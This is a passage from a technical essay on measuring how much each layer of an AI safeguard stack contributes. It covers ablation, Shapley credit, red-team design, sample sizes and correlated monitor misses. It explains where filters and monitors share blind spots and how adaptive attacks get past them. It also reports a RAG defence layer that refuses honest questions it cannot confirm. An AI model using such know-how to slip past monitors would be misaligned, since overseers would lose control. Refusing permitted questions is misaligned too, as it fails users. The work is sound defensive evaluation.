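Adding a safeguard can make a system less safe. *NRT-Bench* (2026) tested AI models as operators of simulated safety-critical control rooms. With the other defences held fixed, switching on the full set of guardrails cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.4 mini by 16.7 percentage points but raised it by 9.8 points for Claude Haiku 4.5. The suggested explanation is that the guardrails react to structured messages, such as requests for an action, and Claude wrote more of its harmful messages as ordinary prose. That would explain why the guardrails didn't protect Claude, but not why attacks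 succeeded more often with them on.

Shapley's formula works even when a safeguard's contribution is negative, but splitting credit equally among the safeguards that caught an action doesn't. If one catch is always enough to prevent a failure and the safeguards don't affect each other, a single test in which every safeguard checks every action gives all the Shapley values. Otherwise, evaluators have to test every combination of safeguards, or at least a sample of them, and ten safeguards have 1,024 combinations.

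### Which score for which decision

Marginal contribution, like the but-for test, is the right score for deciding whether to remove exactly one layer. Log credit is useful for deciding the order of the layers, which affects the cost of running them but not how many harmful actions get through. If the filter runs first, the two monitors make 110 checks on the 1,000 harmful actions (100 by B and 10 by C). If the monitors run first, they make 1,100. Running the filter first therefore saves a lot on harmful actions if it is much cheaper to run than the monitors. But harmless actions must pass all three safeguards in any order, so the saving on total traffic is small when harmful actions are rare.

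A company adding a layer needs to know how many of the actions that still get past its existing safeguards the new layer would catch. In the invented stack, that is at most 5, however high the candidate's solo score. Solo scores are enough to decide the choice only for a company that has no safeguards yet and can afford just one. If that company picked monitor B, the filter would then add 90 catches and monitor C only 50, even though their solo scores are identical.

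The Shapley value works well for dividing a fixed budget or bonus, because the shares add up to the total and don't depend on which safeguard ran first. A bonus pool of $995,000 would give the filter's team $345,000 and each monitor's team $325,000. The Shapley value is less useful for deciding where to spend the next dollar, because that depends on which improvement would stop some of the 5 remaining leaks, and we can't infer that from shares of past catches.

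The dashboard of blocked actions that many companies already have can mislead them if they use it for all of these decisions. It shows log credit, so a team can raise its monitor's count just by getting the monitor moved to the front. Improving the first layer also lowers the counts of every layer behind it, and a manager might conclude that those later layers have got worse. A falling total is also ambiguous, because the agent may be attempting fewer harmful actions or the safeguards may be missing more of them.

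Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, found a large gap of this kind in BARBICAN, a layered gateway that their group built to screen an AI agent's tool calls for malicious instructions. They ran it on 25,000 prompts, half of them malicious. One stage, which compares each input with 118 stored patterns, blocked 2,132 inputs. When they switched that stage off, the gateway let through only 464 more inputs, so other parts of it still blocked at least 1,668 of the 2,132. A dashboard that credited the stage with all 2,132 blocks would have overstated what it added by a factor of more than four. These counts also don't separate malicious inputs from harmless ones.

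### Are the Shapley axioms right for safeguards?

The usual argument for the Shapley value is that it is the only way of dividing the total that satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the total.
- Symmetry: two safeguards that add the same amount to every combination get the same share.
- Dummy: a safeguard that adds nothing to any combination gets nothing.
- Additivity: if the actions fall into types, a safeguard's overall share is the sum of its shares for each type.

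Symmetry and dummy are hard to dispute. Additivity is reasonable for counts of actions, since a company can score file leaks and unauthorized purchases separately and add the results. It is less convenient when harms combine. Two leaks that each reveal half of a password do little damage separately and a lot together, so the company has to value them jointly. Efficiency is the most debatable. It is necessary for dividing a budget, but a safeguard's importance in reducing risk need not be a share of a fixed total. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023) make this point in *Feature Importance* about using Shapley values to score how much each input variable matters in a statistical model. They see no reason to expect importance to add up when the variables interact.

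They also ask why anyone should care how a variable performs in all the poor models in the average. The same objection applies to safeguards. The filter gets 300 of its 345 from the case in which it is the only safeguard, and each monitor gets 300 of its 325 the same way. About 90% of the credit therefore comes from stacks that nobody would deploy. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) goes further and attributes misleading Shapley scores in AI explanations partly to combinations that should not count at all. The argument has also come up in epidemiology, where Mason and Tu quote a complaint by Rowe and colleagues that averages over hypothetical removals of risk factors "do not represent realistic scenarios."

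One reply is that the average is meant to evaluate a safeguard across possible stacks, not to describe the current one. Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, calls the value an a priori evaluation of a player's prospects. Which other safeguards will operate alongside a given one is uncertain, because companies reconfigure their stacks and layers break, as OpenAI's isolation did in September 2026.

This is a fair reply, but it justifies a much smaller adjustment than the Shapley value makes. Suppose each of the other two safeguards works 99% of the time, independently. The filter's expected contribution is then 0.9801 × 45 + 0.0198 × 90 + 0.0001 × 900, or about 46, and each monitor's is about 6.4, close to their marginal contributions of 45 and 5. The Shapley value averages the same calculation over every reliability from 0% to 100%, weighted equally. That might be sensible for someone who knows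 nothing about the other safeguards, but a company that runs them has some idea of how reliable they are.

Another reply is to average only over realistic orders. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, discuss a version of this that drops the symmetry axiom, and object that its results are sensitive to the modeller's assumptions. If the filter always runs first and the monitors can run in either order, the filter gets 900 and each monitor gets 47.5. These figures are averaged log credit, so they have the same bias towards whichever safeguard runs first.

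Redundancy is the other serious problem. The Shapley values of 345 and 325 make the filter and the monitors look nearly equal, although the filter's marginal contribution is nine times as large. Kumar and colleagues show that adding a redundant copy of one variable changes the scores of all the others, and the same happens with safeguards. If a team installs an exact copy of the filter, the stack still stops 995 actions, but each filter now gets 243.75 and each monitor 253.75. The filters' combined share rises from 345 to 487.5. A team could get the same increase by persuading the scorer to count two identical instances of its filter separately.

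The copy also shows why a Shapley ranking is a bad way to choose a smaller stack. *MinShap* (2026) makes the same point about choosing variables for statistical models. If a company could keep only two of the four safeguards and chose them by Shapley score, it would keep the two monitors, which now score highest, and stop 950 actions, whereas one filter and one monitor would stop 990.

### Scoring pairs of safeguards

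A score for each pair can show the redundancy that individual scores miss. The simplest one subtracts the two marginal contributions from the loss when both safeguards go:

interaction = extra leaks without both − extra leaks without the first − extra leaks without the second

For the monitors this is 95 − 5 − 5 = 85. For the filter and either monitor, it is 95 − 45 − 5 = 45. Each result is the number of actions that exactly those two safeguards catch, so removing both monitors because each looks dispensable would let through 85 actions that removing either one alone would not. The calculation measures how far two safeguards substitute for each other, not whether they miss the same actions. If all three safeguards missed actions independently, every pair would score 81.

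Other interaction scores start from an empty stack and are harder to explain to a manager. Monitors B and C stop 950 actions together and 900 each alone, so the pair's score is 950 − 900 − 900 = −850. The score is negative because the catches overlap, but it looks as if combining the monitors did harm, even though the pair stops 50 more actions than either monitor alone. Ho, Zhang and Brucker (2026), in *Explainable Security Investment*, say that such negative scores make results for cybersecurity controls harder to interpret. They propose a measure that avoids negative scores for combinations that significantly improve security. *Joint Shapley values* (2021) extends the axioms to groups, so that the scores of all groups up to a chosen size add up to the total. For a stack of three, I expect most readers would find the eight-row table clearer than any of these measures.

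### False alarms and cost

All of these scores count only catches, so a safeguard can score higher by blocking too much. For example, a fourth safeguard that blocked every action, harmful or not, would make the agent useless. But if it were added to the invented stack, it would get 1,000 solo catches and the highest Shapley value of the four, about 282, compared with 244 for the filter and 237 for each monitor.

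The pattern-matching stage in BARBICAN is a less extreme case. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş found that 464 inputs would have got through without it, of which 258 were malicious and 206 were harmless. That is a poor tradeoff even on a benchmark where half the inputs are malicious, unless a missed attack does much more harm than a false alarm. If only 1% of inputs were malicious and the stage's rates stayed the same, it would catch about 21 more attacks per 100,000 inputs and raise about 1,630 more false alarms.

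A company that is deciding whether to keep a safeguard can put catches and costs together:

net value = (extra leaks prevented × cost of a leak) − (extra false alarms × cost of a false alarm) − running cost

Suppose monitor C costs $1,000 to run and blocks 200 harmless actions that no other safeguard would block, each of which wastes $20 of an employee's time. The monitor then costs $5,000 in total and prevents 5 leaks, so it is worth keeping if the average leak would cost more than $1,000. The filter prevents 45 leaks, so at the same total cost it would be worth keeping if the average leak cost more than about $111. A false alarm counts toward the cost of keeping monitor C only if no other safeguard, such as monitor B, would block the same harmless action. Similar monitors may well share both false alarms and misses, in which case a near copy adds little protection but also interrupts little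 extra work.

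## Switching safeguards off in tests and red-team exercises

To calculate any of these scores, evaluators need to know how many harmful actions get through when some safeguards are missing. They can measure this through ablation, which means disabling or altering a safeguard in a test to see what changes. The harmful actions can come from a fixed set of test cases or from a red team, a group of people or AI systems that attacks the stack on its owner's behalf.

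### Choosing which combinations to test

Two designs need only k + 1 tests for k safeguards. In the first, evaluators test the full stack, then repeat the test once for each safeguard with only that one removed. In the second, they test with no safeguards, then add them one at a time and retest after each addition. A full factorial design tests every combination, which takes 2ᵏ tests, or 8 for the invented stack of three safeguards.

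Designs that need few test runs measure each safeguard in only one context. Removing a safeguard measures its marginal contribution, while adding safeguards in sequence measures each one's effect on top of those already in place. *MAS-Guard* (2026), which describes guardrails for teams of AI agents, gives an example of adding in sequence. With protections already around each agent, the developers added checks on the subject matter of the agents' messages, and attack success fell from 7.8% to 5.1%. Those checks might have stopped many more attacks if they had been the only defence.

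Readers can also easily mistake separate tests for a sequence in which each new layer removes some of the remaining problems. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) reports 40 security findings with no defences, 25 with refusal rules alone, 6 with usage limits alone and none with the full stack. The usage limits removed all 15 of the findings that the refusal rules removed, so adding the refusal rules to the usage limits would apparently have removed nothing more.

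*A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) tested all eight combinations of three layers around a chatbot that answers from a collection of documents. With no defences, 71.4% of attacks succeeded, and with all three layers 11.3% did. The same eight results give at least two different figures for each layer, in percentage points of attack success:

| Layer | Reduction alone | Reduction when added in this order | Increase when removed from the full stack |
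|---|---|---|---|
| Input screening | 27.2 | 27.2 | 11.1 |
| Source labelling | 19.6 | 12.7 | 15.4 |
| Output check | 32.8 | 20.2 | 20.2 |

Source labelling marks where each piece of text came from so that the model can give it the right authority. It is the weakest layer when used alone, but removing it from the full stack does more damage than removing input screening. An operator who ranked the layers by how well each works alone would therefore remove the wrong one.

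These results come from 284 fixed attacks on older models such as GPT-4o. The figures for false alarms look wrong. Input screening alone stopped 5.1% of harmless queries, but the full stack stopped only 4.8%. Since input screening runs first, it should stop the same queries whether or not the other layers are on. The paper's explanation, that source labelling lets fewer attacks reach the output check, can't apply to harmless queries because they contain no attack.

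*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) used the same design on a system that answers questions about UK building regulations. The study planted false documents in the system's library and tested three layers of defence. One layer filters out passages from documents that are not on an official list. It raised the share of correct answers to the targeted questions by 43.5 percentage points when it was the only defence, but by only 9.7 points when the other two layers were also on.

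The main reason is a layer that withholds any answer it cannot confirm from the cited sources. The combinations that included this layer refused 69% to 80% of the targeted questions, which left few answers for the filter to correct. Attack success fell to zero in two of them, although the layer never identified a contradiction in the main set of tests. It refused because it couldn't confirm the answers. It also refused honest questions for this reason, and accuracy on them fell by 58 to 74 points. An ablation that counts only successful attacks would have made the layer look very good because it would have left out this loss of accuracy.

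### What has to stay the same

If two configurations differ in anything besides the safeguard, evaluators can mistake the effect of that difference for the safeguard's effect. So they have to use the same version of the guarded model in both, with the same instructions and tools. They also have to use the same attacks, or the same budget for finding new ones, and the same rule for deciding whether an attack succeeded.

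Testers have more choice in how to set the remaining safeguards. Keeping those settings fixed measures the immediate effect of removing a safeguard. A company that plans to drop a monitor permanently would probably make its other monitor stricter to compensate, and in that case it should run the test with the stricter setting.

Test results can also depend on when the test is run. One researcher found that restarting the system could change the results for 8 of the 72 targeted questions, when a difference of 5 was enough for statistical significance. The researcher therefore used a single batch for the comparisons that a restart could distort.

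Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) show in *0%, 45%, or 99%* that evaluators also have to control what each safeguard reads. They put a text filter in front of AI models that can also refuse harmful requests, and counted how many of the refusals came from the filter. The filter's share was 41% to 45% when it read the disguised requests that an attacker would send. It fell to 0% when the requests came in a form that the filter doesn't receive, and rose to 99% when the evaluators gave the filter the plain request behind each disguise, which no filter in real use would have. A table of results would normally describe all three tests in the same way. Zhang and colleagues found that some other released test software makes it easy to give a filter the plain request by mistake, though they did not find a published result that this had inflated.

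Their data also show how much a count of blocks can overstate a filter's effect. In the realistic test, the filter blocked 28 to 30 of every 100 requests but cut the number of successful attacks by only 9 to 20, because many of the blocked requests would have failed anyway.

### What "off" means

Switching a safeguard off is simple in the invented stack. Every safeguard checks every action, so removing a filter has the same effect as having it label everything harmless. Many real stacks send only some inputs to the later stages, so whoever runs the test has to decide what happens to the inputs the missing stage would have checked.

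Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş studied this problem in BARBICAN, the tool-call gateway mentioned earlier. Its first stages score each prompt, settle the clear cases, and send the borderline ones to an AI classifier called the arbitrator. The gateway blocks any prompt the arbitrator judges malicious. As a precaution, it also blocks prompts judged harmless unless further rules allow their release. Of the 25,000 test prompts, 7,453 reached the arbitrator, and 96.8% of those were attacks.

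They distinguish four operations that researchers all report as ablation:

- Deletion switches the stage off.
- Substitution leaves the stage in place but replaces its verdict with a constant, such as "malicious" every time.
- Repair corrects a fault in the stage.
- Transplant puts a different classifier in its place.

The number of decisions that changed depended heavily on the operation:

| Operation on the arbitrator | Decisions changed |
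|---|---|
| Deletion, with borderline prompts treated as allowed | 674 |
| Deletion, with borderline prompts left unresolved | 135 |
| Deletion, with the gateway's own fallback | 12 |
| Substitution, always "malicious" | 12 |
| Substitution, always "harmless" | 140 |
| Repair | 55 |
| Transplant of a stronger classifier | 16 |

The largest figure comes from treating all 7,453 borderline prompts as allowed. A later check still blocks 6,767 of them, and the other 686 get through. The normal gateway already let 12 of these through, so 674 decisions change. A conventional ablation would credit the arbitrator with all 674, but most are due to the rule that blocks unresolved prompts, which stopped applying when the arbitrator was off. The gateway's own fallback treats a missing verdict as "malicious", so it gives the same 12 as the first substitution.

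Substitution also puts a limit on what the arbitrator's verdicts can do. Call the set of prompts that reach the arbitrator B, and let A be the part of B that the gateway would release after a "harmless" verdict. The argument then goes:

1. The arbitrator never sees a prompt outside B, so its verdicts can't affect what happens to that prompt.
2. If a prompt is in B but not in A, the gateway blocks it whatever the verdict.
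3. Two versions of the arbitrator can therefore lead to different decisions only on prompts in A.

decisions changed ≤ number of prompts in A

Two test runs are enough to find the size of A. In the first, the arbitrator is set to return "malicious" every time, which blocks every prompt in A. In the second, it always returns "harmless", and all of them are released. The normal gateway released 12 of these prompts and blocked the rest, so the first run changes 12 decisions and the second changes 140. A therefore contains 152 prompts, and no other arbitrator in that position could change more decisions than that.

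The limit holds if the release rules depend only on whether the verdict is "malicious" or "harmless", if the arbitrator doesn't affect decisions on other prompts, and if the gateway carries nothing over from one prompt to the next. One rule in BARBICAN breaks the last condition, but it changed at most one decision in the runs on the arbitrator.

All 152 prompts were attacks, so the best possible arbitrator would have labelled every prompt malicious. This explains the odd results of the other two operations. Correcting a fault in how the original arbitrator read text turned it from a worse-than-chance classifier into a useful one. But the gateway then caught slightly fewer attacks, because the corrected classifier labelled more prompts harmless and the only prompts it could release were attacks. The transplanted classifier correctly recognized 202 harmless prompts, but the gateway still blocked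 them all. When Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş put the same classifier in an earlier stage, which helps to decide where prompts go, it changed 1,015 decisions, and the gateway caught more attacks and raised fewer false alarms.

A company that plans to switch the arbitrator off, and knows what its gateway will do with the unresolved prompts, should use the deletion figure for that arrangement. Substitution is the better test for a company considering a better arbitrator, and in this case it would have saved the company the money.

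Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş examined 19 layered defences against prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in the text that an AI system reads). Sixteen had been tested by removing or isolating parts to measure their contributions. Only one report stated what happened to a stage's inputs when the stage was deleted, and no test replaced a stage's output with a constant verdict. The 19 are a sample, not a systematic review, and include the researchers' own earlier gateway.

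The researchers' own group built BARBICAN, so they had access to every decision it made, but they also chose which changes to test on a system they knew well. They have published the records of all their runs. A bigger concern is that 20,519 of the 25,000 prompts came from the project's own generator, so the exact numbers may not apply to other traffic.

The large gap between deletion and substitution doesn't appear everywhere. In a simulated gateway assembled from public classifiers, about half of the borderline prompts were harmless, and the arbitrator could release 2,009 prompts. Deletion changed 2,253 decisions when the gateway treated borderline prompts as allowed, which is close to the limit, and the arbitrator got 519 more decisions right than the best constant decision. A deletion figure is therefore most suspect when nearly everything that reaches the stage is an attack, or when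 the stage can release very little.

### One set of guardrails, two models

*NRT-Bench*, the simulated control room from the last section, is a factorial experiment with eight combinations. The simulated plant starts in a normal state or with a small accident, the ten guardrails are all on or all off, and a safety adviser is present or absent. Each combination had 72 attack sessions for each model, and an attack succeeded if the plant lost a critical safety function. The 16.7-point drop and the 9.8-point rise already mentioned are two of the eight comparisons that the design allows, and *NRT-Bench* also highlights an 11.1-point drop for GPT-5.4 mini. The full set shows how switching on the guardrails changed attack success, in percentage points:

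| Starting state | Safety adviser | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Present | −16.7 | +9.8 |
| Normal | Absent | −5.6 | −4.9 |
| Accident | Present | −11.1 | 0.0 |
| Accident | Absent | +5.6 | +3.6 |

The paper's text places the 11.1-point drop in the accident runs without an adviser, but its results show the drop in the runs with one. For both models, the guardrails helped in some settings and hurt in others. On average, they lowered attack success by 6.9 points for GPT-5.4 mini and raised it by 2.1 points for Claude Haiku 4.5.

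With 72 sessions per combination, most of these differences could be chance. The 16.7-point drop comes from 13 successful attacks without the guardrails and 1 with them, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 7 to 26 points. The interval for the 11.1-point drop runs from a 27-point drop to a 4-point rise, and the interval for the 9.8-point rise runs from a 6-point drop to a 26-point rise. These intervals treat the sessions as independent, but each combination contained two trials of each of 36 groups of attacks, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. The researchers also used a single random seed and warn that the largest effects need repeated runs.

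The gap of more than 26 points between the two models in the first row is still hard to dismiss. It is fair to conclude that these guardrails helped GPT-5.4 mini in at least one setting and protected Claude Haiku 4.5 less well there. The evidence that they made Claude Haiku 4.5 less safe is much weaker.

Switching from GPT-5.4 mini to Claude Haiku 4.5 also changed one of the safeguards along with the guarded model, because in each run a single model played all five members of the control-room team, including the safety adviser. The change of adviser appears to have mattered, because in the logs, when attackers posed as people in authority, the Claude adviser approved many requests that the GPT adviser rejected. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to keep the same model as the adviser and switch models only in the other four roles.

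### Searching again after each change

Switching off a safeguard and replaying old red-team attempts tends to understate what the safeguard contributes. Suppose a red team has spent a month attacking the full invented stack, including its filter. The team will have learned not to bother with anything the filter would catch, so its attempts include few of the simpler ones an attacker could use with the filter off. Replaying old attempts against a newly added safeguard usually overstates its contribution, because nobody designed those attempts to get past it.

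The second bias can be large. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that defences that allowed few attacks to succeed on a fixed benchmark let through up to 50% once the attacker could adapt to them.

In a fair comparison, the red team searches for new attacks against each configuration, with the same budget each time. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) tested a guard for AI agents this way, running an automated attacker once without the guard and once against the finished version, with the same attack types, number of samples and three rounds of refinement. The guard cut the success rate of privacy attacks from 43.3% to 8.3%, but in the hardest category the rate fell only from 53.3% to 43.3%.

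The result still depends on how the red team searches. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a guard let through 3% of attacks from one automated method and 19% from another, although the second method had a thirtieth of the search budget. *AutoDojo* (2026) found that a new search sometimes does worse than the old attacks. Since a real attacker could use either, evaluators should count a target as breached if an old or new attack succeeds.

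Replay is still the right way to find out whether a change would have stopped known attacks. A company needs to know this after an incident, and whenever it updates a safeguard that used to work. *COHORT* (2026), which tests network defences by replay, calls the method "non-adaptive by construction" and limits its conclusions to attackers who follow a script.

Whether a test uses fresh or replayed attacks can change which model looks safer. When the attacker in *NRT-Bench* generated fresh attacks for each model, it succeeded in 23.7% of sessions against GPT-5.4 mini and 37.5% against Claude Haiku 4.5. When *NRT-Bench* replayed 149 recorded sessions against both models, the success rates were 11.4% and 8.7%, respectively. The recorded sessions are a filtered selection, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable, but a buyer who saw only one set would probably choose a different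 model from a buyer who saw only the other.

### How many attempts a test needs

Removing monitor B from the invented stack raises the leak rate from 0.5% to 1%. Detecting such a small difference takes a large test. The usual formula for the number of attempts in each configuration, or arm, is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two leak rates. The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none (the significance level), and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). With leak rates of 0.005 and 0.01:

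n = 7.85 × 0.014875 / 0.000025 ≈ 4,700

The company therefore needs about 4,700 attempts with monitor B and another 4,700 without it. With only 1,000 in each arm, it would detect the difference about one time in four and might otherwise conclude that monitor B does nothing. Removing the filter raises the leak rate to 5%, a difference the company can detect with only about 200 attempts per arm. A safeguard that overlaps more with the others adds less, so measuring its effect requires a larger test.

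Tests of AI systems are often far smaller than this. *Capable but Careless* (2026) measured how often computer-using agents disclose private information, with 117 cases in each arm of its main study. By its own calculation, that was enough to detect differences of about 11.7 percentage points with 80% power.

A full factorial design tests every combination of safeguards switched on and off. At 4,700 attempts per combination, three safeguards take 37,600 attempts and ten take 4.8 million. Evaluators need far fewer attempts if they want only a safeguard's average effect, because they can pool all the combinations that include it and compare them with all those that don't. Pooling doesn't give them this advantage when they want the safeguard's effect in one particular stack, which is usually what a company needs.

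Testing many differences also produces more false discoveries. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) corrected for 45 comparisons by lowering its significance threshold from 5% to 0.11%. The same correction would raise the number of attempts needed from 4,700 to about 10,000.

A test may also end with no leaks at all. If the true leak rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest leak rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result:

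p ≈ 3/n

No leaks in 300 attempts means the leak rate is probably below 1%, and no leaks in 3,000 means it is probably below 0.1%. If a stack has no leaks in 300 attempts both with and without monitor B, the company learns only that both rates are probably below 1%. The monitor could still be preventing most of the leaks that would otherwise occur.

The rule assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble those the stack will face. Three hundred small variations on one idea are much closer to a single attempt than to three hundred independent ones. Kaur (2026) adds in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a harm rate always depends on how the testers try to produce the harm as well as on the model.

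An unsuccessful red-team campaign can be strong evidence that a system is safe. Suppose a campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. If it does not succeed, the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. Kaur calculates that a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide equally strong evidence that a system's harm rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. The 90% and 10% figures are illustrative, and few red teams know their own. A team could estimate the first by attacking systems with known weaknesses, but to estimate the second it would need systems that it knows to be safe.

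### Paired attempts and shadow mode

Companies can use a smaller test if they run the same attempts with monitor B on and again with it off. They then count only the attempts whose result changes, as in McNemar's test, a standard method. If monitor B made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of six changes all going in the same direction would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%.

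In the invented stack, removing monitor B turns a stop into a leak in 5 of every 1,000 attempts and changes no other results. About 1,600 attempts give an 80% chance of seeing at least six such changes. Each attempt has to run twice, with and without B, so the test takes about 3,200 runs instead of 9,400.

The saving is smaller with real AI systems, because their behaviour varies from run to run and some attacks succeed only when the safeguard is on. *EvoSafeHarness* (2026) compared 1,050 pairs of attacks with and without its defence. The defence stopped 385 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 11 attacks succeeded only when it was on. Those 11 could be due to random variation or to harm done by the defence, and only repeated runs could show which.

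Pairing attempts also has the drawbacks of replay, since both configurations face the same attempts. A red team can avoid these drawbacks by pairing goals instead. For each harmful outcome on a fixed list, it runs a new search against each configuration for a way to cause that outcome, then compares the results goal by goal.

Shadow mode reduces the number of runs further. A safeguard in shadow mode checks every action and records whether it would have blocked it, but does not stop anything. A company can run the whole invented stack this way in a closed test environment, where a harmful action does no damage. A single pass over the 1,600 attempts then shows what every combination of safeguards would have stopped, and fills in all eight rows of the table.

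Researchers can calculate the effect of switching off a safeguard from recorded verdicts only if those verdicts are enough to determine the outcome. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş recorded 51 items of information about each prompt as it passed through BARBICAN, including every stage's score and verdict. They still reran all 25,000 prompts through the live gateway for each change they tested. Calculating the results from the records would have meant assuming that the later stages would behave as before, which was part of what they wanted to find out.

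In live use, shadow mode is safest for a safeguard the company is considering, because the existing ones keep working. Switching off a working safeguard to see what gets through is much riskier and belongs in a closed environment.

The model's own refusals need a separate test. When a filter blocks a request, the model never answers it, so the log can't show whether the model would have refused. The company can find out by sending the blocked requests to an unfiltered copy of the model in a closed environment.

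Shadow mode can't show how an agent would respond to being stopped. If the filter blocks an agent's first attempt, the agent may give up or try a different route. In shadow mode the first attempt succeeds, so the agent has no reason to try another route, and the company doesn't learn whether its monitors would have caught a second attempt.

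## Why safeguards miss the same cases, and how to measure it

Two safeguards have correlated misses when they miss the same cases more often than they would if their misses were independent. In the invented stack, monitors B and C share 50 misses, but would be expected to share only 10 if their misses were independent.

### Measuring the overlap

The usual measure of correlation between two yes-or-no events is φ (phi). For two safeguards with miss rates p₁ and p₂, independence predicts that both miss a share p₁p₂ of the harmful actions. φ compares the actual joint miss rate with that prediction:

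φ = (joint miss rate − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

The same equation can be rearranged to give the joint miss rate:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

For monitors B and C, φ is (0.05 − 0.01) / 0.09, or about 0.44. It is 0 for the filter and either monitor, and 1 for a monitor and its exact copy.

When safeguards are better, the same φ raises their joint miss rate above what independence predicts by a larger factor. Two monitors that each miss 1% of actions, with a φ of 0.44, would jointly miss about 0.45%. That is 45 times the rate independence predicts, compared with 5 times for B and C.

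Reliability engineers more often use the beta factor, the share of a component's failures that come from a cause that makes the other components fail too. The simplest version for two safeguards with the same miss rate p assumes that a share β of each one's misses has a common cause and that the rest are independent:

joint miss rate = βp + [(1 − β)p]²

With p = 0.1 and a joint miss rate of 0.05, β is about 0.47. This is slightly lower than the 50% chance that C misses an action B has missed, because a few of their shared misses are coincidences. A beta factor calculated this way measures how large a common cause would have to be to produce the overlap, but it is not evidence that one exists.

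Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, proposes a measure that is easier to explain to a manager. It gives the number of independent layers that would leak as much as the real stack does:

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Here g is the geometric mean of the safeguards' miss rates, which is √(p₁p₂) for two safeguards. Monitors B and C together count as ln(0.05) / ln(0.1), or 1.30 layers.

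| Safeguards | Joint miss rate | φ | Beta factor | Equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter and one monitor | 1% | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Monitors B and C | 5% | 0.44 | 0.47 | 1.30 |
| Monitor B and an exact copy | 10% | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

The three safeguards together are worth 2.30 layers, so the second monitor adds 0.30 of a layer to the filter and the first monitor.

Both φ and the layer count are harder to interpret when the miss rates are unequal. Suppose one safeguard misses 5% of actions, another misses 50%, and the weaker one catches nothing that the stronger one misses. The overlap is as large as it can be, yet φ is only 0.23 and the layer count is 1.62. Yang therefore reports the lowest possible layer count, or floor, next to every result. A buyer who saw the 1.62 without its floor might pay for a second safeguard that adds nothing.

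### Difficulty alone is enough

Safeguards can miss the same cases even when they don't share training data, a developer, or anything else that would obviously explain it. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) proved this for N-version programming in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately and a computer takes a majority vote of the outputs. Their argument applies equally well to monitors.

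Suppose 10% of harmful actions are hard to recognize and 90% are easy. A monitor of a certain type misses a hard action with probability 0.7 and an easy one with probability 1/30. Two such monitors have separate developers and share no data, and for any given action, a miss by one doesn't change the chance that the other misses it. Each monitor's miss rate is:

0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 1/30 = 0.07 + 0.03 = 10%

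Both monitors miss a hard action with probability 0.7² and an easy one with probability (1/30)², so their joint miss rate is:

0.1 × 0.49 + 0.9 × 1/900 = 0.049 + 0.001 = 5%

These are the figures for monitors B and C, and in this example 49 of their 50 shared misses would be among the 100 hard actions. Learning that B missed an action makes it much more likely that the action is hard, and therefore that C missed it too.

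For the general result, let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen monitor of this type misses action x. The average miss rate is E[θ], where E means the average over all the actions the stack faces. Two monitors chosen independently both miss x with probability θ(x)², so:

joint miss rate = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the product of the miss rates. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which is never negative and is zero only if θ is the same for practically every action. So monitors chosen this way miss independently only if practically all actions are equally hard for them. In the example, the variance is 0.04, which is the whole difference between 1% and 5%.

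Adding monitors of the same type lowers the joint miss rate slowly. Three would jointly miss 3.4% of actions, and it would take nine to get below the 0.5% that the invented stack misses with one filter and two monitors.

A majority vote does worse still. If an action is blocked only when most monitors flag it, a panel of three misses 8.1% and a panel of five misses 8.4%. The miss rate approaches 10% as the panel grows, because the majority is nearly always wrong about the hard actions. Eckhardt and Lee asked whether adding versions always helps, and in this example it does not. A company with several monitors should therefore think carefully before replacing "any monitor can block" with a vote to cut false alarms.

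The measured correlation also depends on the test set. If evaluators tested the two monitors only on hard actions, each would miss 70% of them and both would miss 49%, the rate expected if their misses were independent, so φ would be 0. The misses would still be correlated in use, where hard and easy actions are mixed.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to designs that come from different methods, so that each has its own pattern of difficulty. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, writes the resulting joint miss rate in this form:

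joint miss rate = E[θ₁] × E[θ₂] + Cov(θ₁, θ₂)

The covariance is positive if actions that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and zero if the two difficulties are unrelated. If the filter misses 10% of the hard actions and 10% of the easy ones, this model reproduces every row of the invented table.

The covariance can also be negative, in which case the safeguards together miss fewer actions than they would if they failed independently. Suppose a different filter misses only 1% of the actions that are hard for the monitors but 11% of the rest. Its overall miss rate is still 10%. Together with both monitors it would leak 0.06% of actions, less than the 0.1% expected if three safeguards with 10% miss rates failed independently. To get this effect, a designer has to look for a method that is strong where the monitors are weak. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant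 Software* calls this forced diversity, in contrast to the diversity that arises when teams simply work separately.

### The Knight-Leveson experiment

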